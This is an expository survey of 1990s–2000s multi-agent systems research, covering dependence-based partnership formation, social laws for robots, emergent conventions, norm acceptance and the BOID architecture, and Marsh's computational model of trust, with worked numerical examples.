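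An agent that receives a proposal first checks whether the sender has mistaken beliefs about the agent. If so, it refuses and says why. It also corrects its own mistaken beliefs about the sender. Then it works out its goal situation for the goal the sender has offered to help with. It refuses if it does not have that goal or can reach it alone. If it has the goal but no plan, it accepts, because the proposal makes the goal achievable. If it depends on others to reach the goal, it accepts only if the sender is among the partners it would have chosen itself.

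B therefore accepts A's proposal, since it depends on A for the paper and only A can edit. C would refuse, because A offers it nothing. Under these rules, a proposal based on unilateral dependence is unlikely to succeed, though the ranking includes it as a last resort. A would have to offer C something in return, such as a promise of later computing slots, but the mechanism has no step for negotiating this. Morgado and Gaspar describe a model by E. Alonso that combines the two approaches, in which agents first recognise how they depend on each other and then exchange offers.

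### How a refusal exposes a false belief

Suppose B has lost access to the analysis software and A does not know it. A still infers a mutually believed reciprocal dependence and states this in a proposal to B. B's entry for itself no longer includes the analysis, so B infers that it needs A but A does not need B. Because this conflicts with the proposal, B refuses and replies that it cannot run the analysis. A then deletes that action from its entry for B.

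A mismatch of this kind is reliable evidence of an error. Sichman and Demazeau proved that if one agent infers a mutually believed dependence and the other does not, their descriptions of each other must differ. Both agents use the same rules of inference, so if they had the same entries for both of them, they would reach the same result. There is also an error when each agent infers a locally believed dependence of the same type between them, because A then believes that the two-way need follows from A's plans but not from B's, and B believes the opposite.

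The mismatch does not always show which agent is wrong. If A thinks that B needs A's editing and B infers no such need, B may not know that A can edit, or A may not know that B can edit for itself. Sichman and Demazeau worked out which errors each pair of results implies when two agents have the same plans and know this.

In the 2001 version, when A has two conflicting pieces of information about B, it prefers what B says about itself, then A's own inferences about B, then A's own perceptions, and finally what third parties say about B. If two sources are not comparable, A believes the more recent information.

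Some errors go undetected because agents discover them only by interacting. Suppose A does not know that C can run the analysis. A will not ask C, and C will not approach A, because C can produce its own forecast alone. Sichman and Demazeau found the same pattern among their combinations, with one agent having power over another though neither may ever discover it.

### DEPNET and DEPINT

Two programs used the mechanism. DEPNET simulates small societies, and DEPINT is an open system in which agents form partnerships. In the 1995 paper that presented DEPNET, Conte and Sichman distinguished models in which other agents mainly limit what an agent can achieve from models in which agents' different skills extend what each can achieve. They placed dependence theory in the second group.

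*DEPINT* (Sichman, 1998) reports a series of runs set in a research laboratory. The central agent, ag5, has three goals: writing a paper on social simulation and multi-agent systems (importance 30), writing a paper on multi-agent systems alone (importance 20), and reviewing an article (importance 10). Both papers require someone who can use the typesetting language LaTeX, which ag5 cannot use. In every run, ag5 picks its most important achievable goal. A goal is achievable if it has a plan for which agents present in the run can perform every action.

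| Agents present with ag5 | What ag5 tries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | The review | ag5 does it alone, since neither paper is achievable |
| ag6 and ag7, who know LaTeX but need nothing from ag5 | The multi-agent paper | Both refuse, and ag5 returns to the review |
| ag6, ag7 and ag8, who knows LaTeX and wants to write the same paper but has no plan | The multi-agent paper | ag5 asks ag8 first, and ag8 accepts |
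| ag9 only, whom ag5 wrongly believes able to write the section on social simulation | The social simulation paper | ag9 corrects the mistake, and ag5 returns to the review |

In the third run, ag5 infers a locally believed mutual dependence with ag8, because ag8 has no plan from which it could draw the same conclusion. In the fourth, ag9 also wants to write the paper and has no plan for it, so it would have accepted if it had been able to write the section. It refuses only because of ag5's error, and ag5 gives up a goal that was never achievable.

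The runs show that the rules work together as intended, and that an agent can change its goal and its partner without central control. They are demonstrations with at most four agents at once, and do not measure whether agents that reason about dependence achieve more than agents that do not. Much of the uncertainty came from the user, who typed in what an agent perceived or inferred and decided which agent would take the initiative. DEPINT limited partnerships to two agents and did not handle simultaneous proposals.

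Sichman also argued that DEPINT needs less communication than the Contract Net. A DEPINT agent introduces itself to everyone once, when it enters, and then sends proposals only to suitable partners, whereas a Contract Net manager announces every task. This advantage depends on agents staying for some time, because an agent that enters, makes one request and leaves broadcasts as often as a manager with one task. The descriptions that DEPINT agents store of each other can also go out of date, while a Contract Net bid describes the bidder's state when the task comes up.

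### Several helpers, shared needs and exchange in groups

So far A has considered B and C separately, but each affects how strongly A depends on the other. *Dependence graphs* (Sichman and Conte, 2002) extended the two-party theory to links among many agents, within and between groups. A dependence network sets out the needs of a single agent, and a dependence graph combines the needs of all the agents to show where groups might form.

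An agent has an OR-dependence on several others when it needs any one of them, and an AND-dependence when it needs all of them. According to Boissier (2024), in *Multi-Agent Coordination*, OR-dependence weakens an agent's dependence on the others and AND-dependence strengthens it. A has an OR-dependence on B and C for the analysis. If B demanded too much editing, A could in principle turn to C, so each has less power over A than it would have as the only analyst. B has no alternative to A for editing, so A appears to have the better position.

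C can in principle run the analysis, but it has no reason to. If A has nothing to offer C, B's power over A is almost as great as if C were absent. Counting the agents that could help A therefore overstates A's freedom unless one also considers which of them would agree to help.

Suppose C controls today's computing slot, and B needs it to run A's analysis. A then needs both B's action and C's resource, which is an AND-dependence. Having a second analyst available does not reduce C's power over the slot. The six dependence situations do not cover this case because Sichman and Demazeau left resources out of them. They had separated needs for actions from needs for resources for a practical reason. Asking a colleague to translate a word interrupts the colleague's work, but borrowing the colleague's dictionary does not. They left the question of how to compare the two kinds of need to later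 work.

The definition of control also has difficulty with resources. D'Inverno and Luck pointed out that many people may use one printer, that a manager may have priority on it, and that only one person at a time can use a desk in a shared office. The slot is like the desk, and an entry that only lists it among C's resources does not show whether A has a claim to it tomorrow. D'Inverno and Luck also noted that plans in the 1994 model could not include two agents acting together, such as to lift a table.

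Other researchers analysed the power of whole groups. Sviatoslav Brainov and Tuomas Sandholm published a group model in 1999. In *Power and dependence relations in groups of agents* (2004), Boella, Sauro and Van der Torre derived power and dependence from the goals and skills of individual agents. They treated social and organisational structures as emergent properties of a collection of individuals.

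A group model can find exchanges that pairwise reasoning misses. Suppose B can no longer run the analysis, and C now needs its data cleaned, which only B can do. Then A needs C, C needs B, and B needs A. The dependence within each pair is unilateral, so every proposal fails under DEPINT's rules. But all three agents would reach their goals if A edited B's paper, B cleaned C's data and C ran A's analysis.

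Caire, van der Torre and Villata, in *Combining Norms, Roles, Dependence and Argumentation in Agreement Technologies*, express this with a condition from Sauro's work called *do ut des*, Latin for "I give so that you may give". An agent helps another only if doing so enables the helper, directly or indirectly, to satisfy one of its own goals. In a graph of who depends on whom, every link in an acceptable agreement must therefore belong to a closed loop. A's request to C meets the condition only as part of the loop of A, C and B.

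A loop is necessary but not sufficient, because some agent may give up more than it gets. Caire and colleagues therefore attach numbers to each link. In their example, a lift is worth 3 to Arthur from Betty and 2 from Cathy. He gives up 1 in either arrangement, so his net gain is 2 with Betty and 1 with Cathy. Cathy has one free seat and would gain 1 by taking either Arthur or another passenger, Dana. Arthur depends on both drivers, and the numbers are needed to predict that he will choose Betty, which leaves Cathy free to take Dana.

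With costs and benefits added, dependence theory comes closer to the game theory that Conte and Castelfranchi had criticised. In *Dependence Theory via Game Theory*, Grossi and Turrini set out to unify the two theories, which they noted were often presented as rivals. They thought game theory could give dependence theory the mathematical foundations it lacked, and could itself take account of dependence. A related paper, *Dependence in games and dependence games*, describes dependence theory as still having several versions and no unified form. In A's case the two theories complement each other, since dependence identifies the possible partners and utilities determine how much editing an analysis is worth.

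### The four principles

Sichman and Demazeau state four principles that their agents follow.

1. **Non-benevolence.** Each agent decides for itself whether to cooperate.
2. **Sincerity.** Agents communicate only what they believe, as the Contract Net also assumed.
3. **Self-knowledge.** Each agent has a complete and correct description of itself, though its beliefs about others may be wrong.
4. **Consistency.** Agents do not keep contradictory beliefs about one another, and revise them when they detect a contradiction.

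The mechanism would still work without the principle of non-benevolence. If all agents were benevolent, C would run the analysis as readily as B, and ordering the partners would be unnecessary but harmless. The principle also assumes less than it seems to, because these agents follow known rules about when to accept. Sichman acknowledged that an agent might refuse because it had already joined another partnership for the same goal, a possibility that DEPINT did not take into account.

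Without consistency, A could believe both that B can run the analysis and that B cannot. A could then infer both that it depends on B and that it does not, and B's refusal would not stop A from asking again.

Failures of self-knowledge are harder to detect. Suppose A and B both believe that B can run the analysis, but it cannot. Their descriptions agree, so the proposal shows no mismatch and B accepts. Comparing dependence situations reveals disagreements between agents but not mistakes they share, so the error appears only when the analysis fails. Sichman saw one possible benefit in relaxing the self-knowledge principle, since an agent could then learn from others about new uses for its abilities.

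The principles also do not specify how an agent learns another's plans. In 1996 d'Inverno and Luck called requiring complete and correct knowledge of those plans untenable, because an autonomous agent can only infer another's plans and goals from its behaviour. DEPINT agents avoid this problem by announcing their goals, actions, resources and plans when they enter, which makes their sincerity more important.

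If B can lie, it can claim that it runs analyses and get A to edit for it before A discovers the truth. Sichman and Demazeau recognised that a false claim of ability could be a strategy for gaining social power. Their rule for resolving contradictions would make such a lie more effective, because A believes what B says about itself over its own observations, even though A may have watched B fail at an analysis. Sichman concluded that the rule would have to change if agents could cheat, and A would then need a way to judge how far to believe B.

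## Norms as design constraints and as beliefs, 1992 to 2001

Bargaining and social reasoning both deal with one encounter at a time. If A and C want the same computing slot every day, they must reach a new agreement each time. A standing rule that they take alternate days would make this unnecessary. Researchers in the 1990s developed two accounts of such rules. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz, in joint papers from 1992 onward, treated a rule as a restriction that programmers build into every agent. Conte and Castelfranchi treated it as something an agent must recognise, may decide to adopt, and can break.

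### Traffic laws for robots

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, gave the example of a plan to put about 100 mobile robots in a building at Stanford, programmed individually by members of the department. A single programmer for all the robots would have to foresee every way they could obstruct each other, and revise the programs whenever a robot joined or left. If everyone programmed without restrictions, the robots would have to settle each near-collision on the spot, by negotiating or by appealing to a central controller, and there might be too many near-collisions to handle. A social law lies between these extremes. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, they avoid head-on collisions without negotiation or a controller.

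Shoham and Tennenholtz worked out such laws for an idealised *n* by *n* grid, like the aisles of a warehouse. The number of robots, *m*, is small compared with *n*. At each step a robot moves to a neighbouring point or waits, and two robots collide if they are at the same point. Robots receive destinations at unpredictable times.

If the robots cannot sense each other, a law can require them all to keep moving around one fixed loop that passes through every point. They never collide, but a robot may have to travel around the whole grid, about *n*² steps, to reach the point next to it. Because the law fixes every move, each robot's programmer has nothing left to plan.

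A better law is possible if each robot can sense others one point away. It divides the grid into blocks with roads between them.

1. **Roads.** Every road is one-way, and neighbouring parallel roads run in opposite directions.
2. **Junctions.** The robot that reaches a junction first goes first. If two arrive together, the one travelling along a column has priority.
3. **Turns.** A robot may change between rows and columns only a small, fixed number of times before it enters a block.
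4. **Blocks.** A robot enters each block at a fixed point, follows a prescribed pattern of moves and waits that lets it reach any point inside, and leaves by a fixed exit.

Under this law, a robot that would need *t* steps alone can reach its destination in about *t* + 2*n* steps, so a trip of *n* steps takes about three times as long. Long trips use almost no extra energy, because a waiting robot can switch off its engine. The robot can still choose the order of its errands, by criteria the law's designer doesn't need to know.

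The best law also depends on the robots' hardware. In this model, a robot's first move after a stop takes longer than its other moves. If it takes only 1.5 times as long, the law can drop the long waits inside blocks, and a trip takes about 1.5 times as long as it would for a robot alone. Shoham and Tennenholtz concluded that robots with better acceleration might be a better investment than a sophisticated communication scheme.

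### What makes a social law useful

To define a good law in general, Shoham and Tennenholtz described an agent by a set of states and a set of actions that move it from one state to another. A constraint is a pair (*a*, *φ*), which forbids action *a* in every state where the condition *φ* is true. A social law is a set of constraints, with at most one for each action. The rule about alternate days would give A the constraint (take the slot, it is C's day).

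A law restricts an agent but also makes the results of its actions more predictable. Without traffic rules, a car that turns left at a junction may complete the turn or crash, depending on what other drivers do. With suitable rules, completing the turn is the only possible result. A stricter law therefore lets an agent rely more on each remaining action, but leaves it fewer actions to choose from.

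The definition of a useful law balances these effects. The designer first picks out the focal states, which are those that an agent may have to start from or reach. A legal plan assigns to each state an action that the law allows there. Then:

*A law is useful if, for any two focal states s₁ and s₂, there is a legal plan that always leads from s₁ to s₂, whatever the other agents do within the law.*

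A law that forbids all movement would prevent collisions, but it is not useful because no robot could reach its destination. Having no law is not useful either if another robot can block the way or cause a crash.

### Why useful laws are hard to find

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete in the number of states. A designer can check a proposed law quickly, but no known method always finds a useful one in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. They proved this by converting 3-SAT, a logic problem, into a problem of designing a law. In 3-SAT, one has to make each variable true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Each clause offers three alternatives, such as "x or y or not-z".

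The conversion gives the agent a row of states, one for each clause, which it must pass through to reach a final state. In each state it has three actions, one for each alternative in the clause. An action such as "x" moves the agent forward only if the law forbids the opposite action, "not-x".

Suppose the first clause is "x or y or not-z" and the second is "not-x or y or z". If the law lets the agent pass the first state by the action "x", it has to forbid "not-x". The agent can then pass the second state only by "y" or "z", which require further prohibitions. The designer must choose consistently along the whole row, just as a variable in 3-SAT must keep the same value in every clause. A useful law exists exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution, so a fast general method for designing laws would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

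Designing a law is slow but happens only once, before the system starts, whereas agents plan all the time. Shoham and Tennenholtz also found cases in which designing a law takes only polynomial time. In one case, each state has few possible transitions, the number of focal states is fixed, the plans between focal states are short, and those plans pass through a predictable sequence of states. Dropping any one of the last three conditions makes the problem NP-complete again. In another case, the agent's state divides into a few components, such as its location and the position of its arm, and only a few laws affect each component.

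### Conventions that arise without a designer

A designer cannot always fix a law in advance. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, imagined factory robots that receive new parts five years after being installed. Either of two attachment widgets will hold the parts together, but two robots that use different widgets need an extra conversion step. The designer could not have told the robots which widget to use, because neither widget existed at the time, but could have given them a general rule for learning from experience.

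In their model, two randomly chosen agents meet at each step, and each picks one of two options. Both receive 1 if they pick the same option and −1 if they differ. Under a rule called highest cumulative reward, an agent switches options if the other option has brought it a higher total payoff over a recent period than its current one. The rule uses only the agent's own payoffs, not the names of the options or the identities of other agents, since a designer could not know these in advance.

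Suppose an agent has used widget 1 in its last four meetings, and only one partner used it too. Its total for widget 1 is 1 − 3 = −2. It has not used widget 2 in this period, so its total for widget 2 is 0, and the agent switches. In this game the rule amounts to adopting whichever option the agent has seen others use more often.

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that the probability of all the agents agreeing approaches one as they keep meeting, and that once they all agree they never change again. The proof relies on the agents' limited memory. From any starting point, some sequence of meetings produces agreement. For example, two agents using the same option could meet repeatedly until the others have forgotten their earlier meetings, and one of the two could then meet each of the others and get them to switch to that option. This sequence is very unlikely at any particular time, but its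 probability is never zero, so given enough time it is almost certain to occur.

This argument allows exponential time, so it does not guarantee agreement at a practical speed. Shoham and Tennenholtz also proved that any rule based only on an agent's own experience needs at least on the order of *n* log *n* meetings to bring *n* agents to a convention. An agent that has not yet met anybody has no evidence for changing its initial choice, and random pairing takes about *n* log *n* meetings to include everyone.

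They measured the actual speed in simulations with 100 agents that started with random choices. Each experiment consisted of 4,000 trials, and in the main series a trial lasted 800 meetings and succeeded if more than 85 agents ended with the same option. There were 3,010 successful trials when agents remembered everything and 3,298 when they erased their memory each time they switched options. Forgetting helped because old meetings reflected choices that other agents had since abandoned. The best results came from remembering roughly the last 200 to 300 meetings in the whole population. With a memory of 3*n* meetings, all the agents agreed in fewer than 3*n* log *n* meetings, close to the theoretical minimum. Adding options slowed the process only moderately, since the number of options had to grow more than fourfold to halve the number of successful trials.

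The theorem also covers the prisoner's dilemma. Shoham and Tennenholtz used "convention" for any restriction that leaves a single action, even if the alternatives are not equally good, so universal cooperation counts as one. In their version, two cooperators receive 1 each, two defectors lose 2 each, and a defector takes 3 from a cooperator. Agents that follow the learning rule eventually all cooperate, but so slowly that Shoham and Tennenholtz considered the rule useless in this game for most practical purposes. Universal cooperation is also less secure than agreement on a widget. An agent that abandoned the learning rule and defected would receive 3 instead of 1 whenever it met a cooperator, whereas an agent gains nothing by using a different widget from everyone else.

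### Norms that work through the agent's mind

A robot may keep to the right because its program contains no alternative, or because keeping right has worked well in the past. It doesn't need to believe that it ought to keep right in either case. Conte and Castelfranchi argued in 1995 that both explanations leave out what distinguishes a norm from other causes of regular behaviour. In their account, a norm works through an agent's beliefs and goals. The agent has to recognise the norm, decide whether to adopt it, and remain able to act against it.

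Deontic logic, the logic of what ought to be, can express this gap between rules and behaviour. The obligation O(*p*) means that *p* ought to be the case. A prohibition of *p* is O(not-*p*), and *p* is permitted if it is not prohibited. O(*p*) does not imply *p*, so it can be true that A ought to leave the slot to C while A is using it. Dignum (1999), in *Autonomous Agents with Norms*, applied this logic to norms at three levels, which he called private, contract and convention. He used speech act theory, which treats utterances such as promises as actions, to model how some of these norms arise.

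In *Autonomous Norm Acceptance* (1999), Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum described how an agent takes on a norm. Suppose C tells A to leave it the slot every other day. This might be a request, which A may refuse, or a norm. To find out, A can check whether the instruction follows from a norm it already recognises, and whether whoever issued it had the authority to. A has no reason to treat the message as a norm if C merely wants the slot, but if the computer's operator issued the rule for all users, A forms a normative belief, which is the belief that the rule obliges it to leave the slot.

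Even with this belief, an autonomous agent such as A adopts the norm as a goal only if it also thinks complying serves a goal it already has, such as avoiding a penalty, keeping the goodwill of other users, or having the slot to itself on its own days. The new goal then competes with A's other goals. An outside observer who sees A take the slot on C's day cannot tell whether A did not know the rule, rejected it, or accepted it but gave priority to something else. Telling A the rule would help only if A did not know it.

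### BOID and a clash between obligation and desire

An agent that can break norms needs a way to decide when to do so. *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) added obligations to the belief-desire-intention model, giving an agent four components: beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. The paper lists fifteen kinds of conflict, four within a single component and eleven between components. For instance, two obligations can conflict when an honest answer would be impolite, and an obligation conflicts with a desire when someone wants to smoke in a non-smoking office.

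The architecture resolves conflicts by ranking the components. Four components have 24 possible orders, but Broersen and colleagues considered only the six that put beliefs first, since letting desires overrule beliefs would be wishful thinking. A "social" agent ranks obligations above desires, a "selfish" agent does the reverse, and a "simple-minded" agent ranks its earlier intentions above both.

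Each component contains if-then rules. The agent starts from its observations and repeatedly applies the highest-ranked rule whose condition is met and whose conclusion does not contradict anything already accepted. It stops when no rule applies. In *BOID\**, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) say the original system was meant to produce goals that an ordinary planning program can then pursue.

For example, suppose A has observed that it is C's day and that its own report is due. It has no earlier plan for the slot, and its rules are these:

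| Component | Rule |
|---|---|
| Belief | If A takes the slot, C's forecast will be late |
| Belief | If A leaves the slot, A's report will be late |
| Obligation | If it is C's day, leave the slot |
| Obligation | If A takes the slot on C's day, tell C |
| Desire | If the report is due, take the slot |

If A is social, it first applies the obligation to leave the slot and then infers that its report will be late. The desire to take the slot now contradicts an accepted conclusion, so A cannot apply it. If A is selfish, it first applies the desire and infers that C's forecast will be late. A can then no longer apply the obligation to leave the slot, but the condition for telling C is met, so A tells C.

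An intention can change the result. If A decided yesterday to take the slot and ranks intentions above obligations, A will take the slot even if A is a social agent. Broersen and colleagues accepted this consequence because intentions exist to keep an agent's behaviour stable. A has to reconsider its plan before the obligation can have any effect.

The obligation to tell C has no counterpart in Shoham and Tennenholtz's model. A forbidden action there has no possible next state, so a social law cannot guide an agent after a violation. Norms that apply after a violation can also affect whether the agent should commit it. In an example that Broersen and colleagues took from earlier work by Dignum and others, Al has promised incompatible tasks to Bob and Chris, and must tell Bob if he will not do Bob's task. The task may be trivial, but failing to warn Bob would make Al look unreliable. Al should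 consider this before he decides, so the full version of the architecture works out several complete sets of consequences and then selects one.

The basic ranking is cruder than the account of norm acceptance because it places all of an agent's obligations above or below all of its desires. A social A would therefore give up the slot even if C's job were trivial and A's were urgent. The calculation could also use a separate rank for each rule, so that a pressing desire could outrank a minor obligation, but somebody would have to supply those ranks.

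### Who bears the cost of obeying

An agent that is free to break a norm may benefit when others obey it. Conte and Castelfranchi simulated this in 1995, and *Normative Reputation and the Costs of Compliance* (Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci, 1998) extended their work. The agents search a grid for food, and the norm protects possession of it. Hales (2002), in *Group Reputation Supports Beneficent Norms*, rebuilt the model with 50 agents and 25 food items on a 10-by-10 grid. Each agent started with 40 units of energy and gained 20 from a meal. It lost 1 unit when it moved, and an attack took 4 units each from the attacker and the victim. Eating took time, so a stronger agent could attack one that was still preparing its food and take the food. Agents that ran out of energy died. Hales ran each condition 100 times, for 2,000 cycles per run.

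The agents followed one of three strategies. Blind agents attacked any neighbour that had food. Strategic agents attacked only neighbours no stronger than themselves. Normative agents also left alone any neighbour that was eating its own food. A food item belonged to the agent nearest to it when it appeared.

When the whole population used one strategy, the norm benefited everyone. The original results follow. Strength is the energy agents had at the end, and inequality is the spread of that energy.

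| Strategy of all agents | Strength | Inequality | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 4,287 | 1,443 | 9,235 |
| Strategic | 4,727 | 1,775 | 4,634 |
| Normative | 5,585 | 604 | 3,018 |

In a population split equally between normative and strategic agents, the normative agents did badly. They spared owners they could have robbed, and much of the benefit went to strategic agents, who still robbed normative agents weaker than themselves. In the original run, the normative agents had a strength of 2,634, compared with 5,897 for the strategic agents.

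Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci then let the norm followers remember cheaters. A norm follower robbed of its own food marked the attacker as a cheater and from then on applied the strategic rule to that agent. In a further version, neighbouring norm followers also shared their lists of cheaters, unless either had marked the other. The table compares these results with Hales's.

| Norm followers' information about cheaters | Original: norm followers | Original: strategic | Hales: norm followers | Hales: strategic |
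|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,634 | 5,897 | 2,800 | 5,384 |
| Own experience | 3,764 | 5,973 | 2,870 | 5,329 |
| Own experience and shared lists | 4,734 | 4,968 | 3,880 | 4,317 |

In the original experiments, sharing information about cheaters made norm followers almost as strong as the strategic agents, who broke the norm. Compared with memory alone, sharing raised the norm followers' strength by 970 and lowered the strategic agents' by 1,005, shifting the burden of the norm onto the agents that broke it. Without sharing, each norm follower could identify a cheater only after being attacked by it. Castelfranchi and colleagues found that norm followers without shared information never matched the cheaters, even in the crowded conditions where they did relatively well.

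The benefit of private memory is less certain. In Hales's version, it raised the norm followers' strength by only 70. His agents acted in a random order, whereas those in the original acted simultaneously. In *Simulating Norms, Social Inequality, and Functional Change in Artificial Societies*, Saam and Harrer (1999) had also rerun the model with agents acting in turn, which prevents several from attacking the same victim at once. Shared lists helped whether agents acted simultaneously or in turn, though strategic agents kept a lead.

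Hales found that norm followers could overtake cheaters by judging whole groups. When every group contained only one type of agent, a single robbery exposed all the cheaters in that group. With ten such groups and shared information, norm followers reached a strength of 4,370 against the cheaters' 3,906. With two groups, they reached 4,559 against 3,730. But when Hales swapped one agent between the two groups, the norm followers fell behind again, with 3,993 against 4,146. Both groups soon had bad reputations, so the norm followers stopped respecting the norm even among themselves.

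These experiments support the claim that obeying a norm can put an agent at a disadvantage when others are free to break it. They are weaker evidence for the rest of the cognitive account. The programmer assigned each agent a strategy at the start, so the agents do not recognise a norm, judge its source or decide to adopt it. The only choice resembling a decision about the norm is whether to follow it when dealing with a known cheater, and a fixed rule determines that too.

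### Certainty against discretion

Other agents can rely on a hard constraint when they plan. If A's program cannot take the slot on C's day, C can promise its forecast to a customer without considering A's goals. If A only believes that it ought to leave the slot free, C has to estimate how A ranks that obligation and how urgent A's report is. Shoham and Tennenholtz's guarantees for the robot grid depend on hard constraints, because one robot driving the wrong way can cause a collision however carefully the others behave.

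The drawback is that the rule still applies when it no longer serves its purpose. If C's forecast is cancelled and the slot will stand idle, the law still forbids A to use it, and nobody benefits. An agent that can break a norm could use the slot and tell C. The road law could cause a similar problem, since a robot must stop behind a stationary one and may not reverse, so a single breakdown could block the road.

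A designer could add exceptions to the law, for example by letting A take the slot when C has no work to run. This preserves certainty, but the designer has to foresee each exception and A has to be able to detect it. Shoham and Tennenholtz noted that ordinary laws also depend on detection, since a ban on leaving garbage in public places assumes that agents can identify garbage and public places. An agent with discretion can deal with a case that nobody foresaw, but it can also mistake its own convenience for a good reason. Hard constraints are therefore preferable where one violation could do serious damage and the exceptions are few and easy to detect.

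Constraints also become harder to justify when agents have different owners. Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledged that the theory assumes agents obey the designer's law, and that separate designers might consider some laws irrational. A's owner gains by removing the constraint if C's owner keeps it, just as strategic agents gained from their neighbours' restraint. Someone then has to make the law worth obeying or enforce it from outside the agents, and later researchers designed institutions to do this.

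### Universal obedience and explicit norms

Social laws require every agent to obey them, and in 1995 Shoham and Tennenholtz left open how much damage a few rogue agents could do to a society. The designer must also know in advance which states agents can be in, what they can do and which states they may need to reach. Shoham and Tennenholtz assumed that all agents have the same capabilities and are subject to the same law, but only for convenience.

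When conventions emerge from experience, no designer has to choose the outcome, but the convergence proof assumes that all agents use the same learning rule and meet at random. It also assumes that agents can tell a good payoff from a bad one, because the theorem depends on whether payoffs are above or below zero.

The cognitive account allows disobedience but requires more of each agent. The agent must store its norms in a form it can reason about, separate from its desires, and tell a legitimate norm from a mere demand. In BOID it must also apply a definite ranking when its norms and desires conflict. Other agents need some idea of that ranking to rely on its compliance.

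Sharing reputations reduced the disadvantage of obeying the norm in the simulations, but it also required assuming that agents report honestly. Norm followers never lied about who had robbed them, and nobody could remove an agent from the list of cheaters. If C could falsely report A as a cheater, the agents that believed C would stop respecting A's property, although A had broken no norm.

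## Trust as a number and as a set of beliefs, 1994 to 2000

Agent A needs B's analysis, but B may overstate its ability or abandon the job halfway. A therefore has to decide whether B is reliable enough to depend on. Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, reduced this decision to a comparison of two numbers, which an agent calculates from its past dealings and from what is at stake. Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), in *Principles of Trust for MAS. Cognitive Anatomy, Social Importance, and Quantification*, started instead from the beliefs that lead one agent to rely on another. ("MAS" stands for multi-agent systems.)

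### Basic, general and situational trust

In Marsh's thesis, trust has a value from −1 up to but not including +1. He distinguished three kinds:

- Basic trust is an agent's overall readiness to trust. It reflects all the agent's experience, and the agent falls back on it when it meets a stranger.
- General trust is how far A trusts B, whatever the task.
- Situational trust is how far A trusts B in a particular situation. Marsh would trust his brother to drive him to the airport, but not to fly the plane.

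A value of 0 means that A has no trust in B, and a negative value means that A distrusts B. A may have no trust in B because they have never met, because A is indifferent, or because B has behaved badly and lost A's trust. Distrust requires evidence against B. In an open system, this distinction keeps A from treating every newcomer as a known cheat.

Marsh excluded +1 because it would represent blind trust. He held that trusting another agent involves considering the evidence about it, and an agent with absolute trust has no reason to do so. He allowed −1 because an agent that completely distrusts another has still considered whether to trust it. But he doubted that such a judgement was wise, since the agent might later meet another that was even less trustworthy.

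### Calculating whether to rely on B

Situational trust is the product of three quantities:

Situational trust = utility × importance × estimated general trust

Utility is what A stands to gain, on a scale from −1 to +1. Importance, from 0 to 1, is how much the situation matters to A. Marsh illustrated the difference with dice in Las Vegas, where winning has enormous utility but playing has little importance, because no rational player expects to win. The last term is A's estimate of how far it can trust B, based on similar situations it remembers. A "realist" takes the average of the remembered values, an "optimist" takes the highest and a "pessimist" the lowest.

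A then compares situational trust with a cooperation threshold:

Cooperation threshold = perceived risk / (perceived competence + estimated general trust) × importance

If situational trust is above the threshold, A relies on B. Marsh supported a variable threshold by quoting the sociologist Diego Gambetta, who argued that the trust we need depends on how willing we are to take risks and how serious a mistake would be. For example, a soldier needs a great deal of trust in an unspoken truce before he will walk in sight of the enemy.

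A can estimate B's competence from how well B has done similar tasks. Marsh acknowledged, however, that he gave few concrete answers about how to calculate risk.

Suppose A remembers three similar jobs, with trust values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. The analysis has a utility of 0.8 and an importance of 0.5, and A puts the risk at 0.4 and B's competence at 0.7. The decision then depends on A's disposition:

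| A's disposition | Estimated general trust | Situational trust | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.13 | Rely on B |
| Realist | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.15 | Rely on B |
| Pessimist | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.22 | Do not rely on B |

For the realist, situational trust is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the threshold is 0.4 / (0.7 + 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.15. Marsh also let agents that regularly return favours lower the threshold by some percentage. In one of his examples they halve it, but halving 0.22 to 0.11 would still leave the threshold too high for the pessimist.

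Importance has no effect on any of these decisions. It multiplies both situational trust and the threshold, so it cancels out when A compares them. If the report became twice as important, the realist's situational trust and threshold would double to 0.48 and 0.31, and it would still rely on B. Marsh considered whether importance should make an agent more careful or more eager to get the job done, but in his main formulas it does neither. He also suggested a version for urgent jobs that divides the threshold by importance, so that importance does affect the decision. At an importance of 0.5, the realist's threshold would be 0.62 and it would not rely on B. At an importance of 1, the threshold would be 0.31 and it would.

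Sometimes an agent has to cooperate even though it trusts the other agent too little to choose to. Marsh gave the example of two agents that each have to move a piece of furniture too heavy to move alone. One agent's situational trust in the other is 0.17, below its threshold of 0.243, but both have strict orders to finish. He proposed several "safety nets", such as taking turns to move each piece a little at a time. A and B could do the same. If each refused to start until the other had finished, neither job would get done. If B instead analysed part of the data before A edited part of the paper, neither could lose much if the other stopped.

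### Experiments in the PlayGround

Marsh tested his formulas in the PlayGround, a program in which agents move around a grid of 10 by 19 squares. When an agent tries to enter an occupied square, the two agents play a round of the prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each receives 3 points, and if both defect, each receives 1. If only one defects, it receives 5 and the other receives nothing. Each agent then adjusts its general trust in the other, adding 10% if both cooperated, adding 1% if only the other cooperated, and subtracting 10% if the other defected.

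The first experiments tested whether a wary agent, which began with a general trust of 0.08, could learn to trust a partner that kept cooperating.

| Wary agent's disposition | Past rounds it remembers | Rounds before it cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Realist | All | Still defecting after 170 |
| Realist | 10 | 127 |
| Realist | 1 | 22 |
| Optimist | All | 13 |
| Optimist | 10 | 13 |

The realist with a full memory gained trust slowly because its low early values held down the average. The optimist used its highest value, which was always the latest one while its partner cooperated. After 112 rounds against the realist with a full memory, the partner had no points and the realist had 555. The partner's trust had fallen only from 0.86 to 0.59, still far too high for it to start defecting. Marsh likened this to what the psychologist Morton Deutsch called pathological trust, in which a person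 goes on trusting despite great risk and loss.

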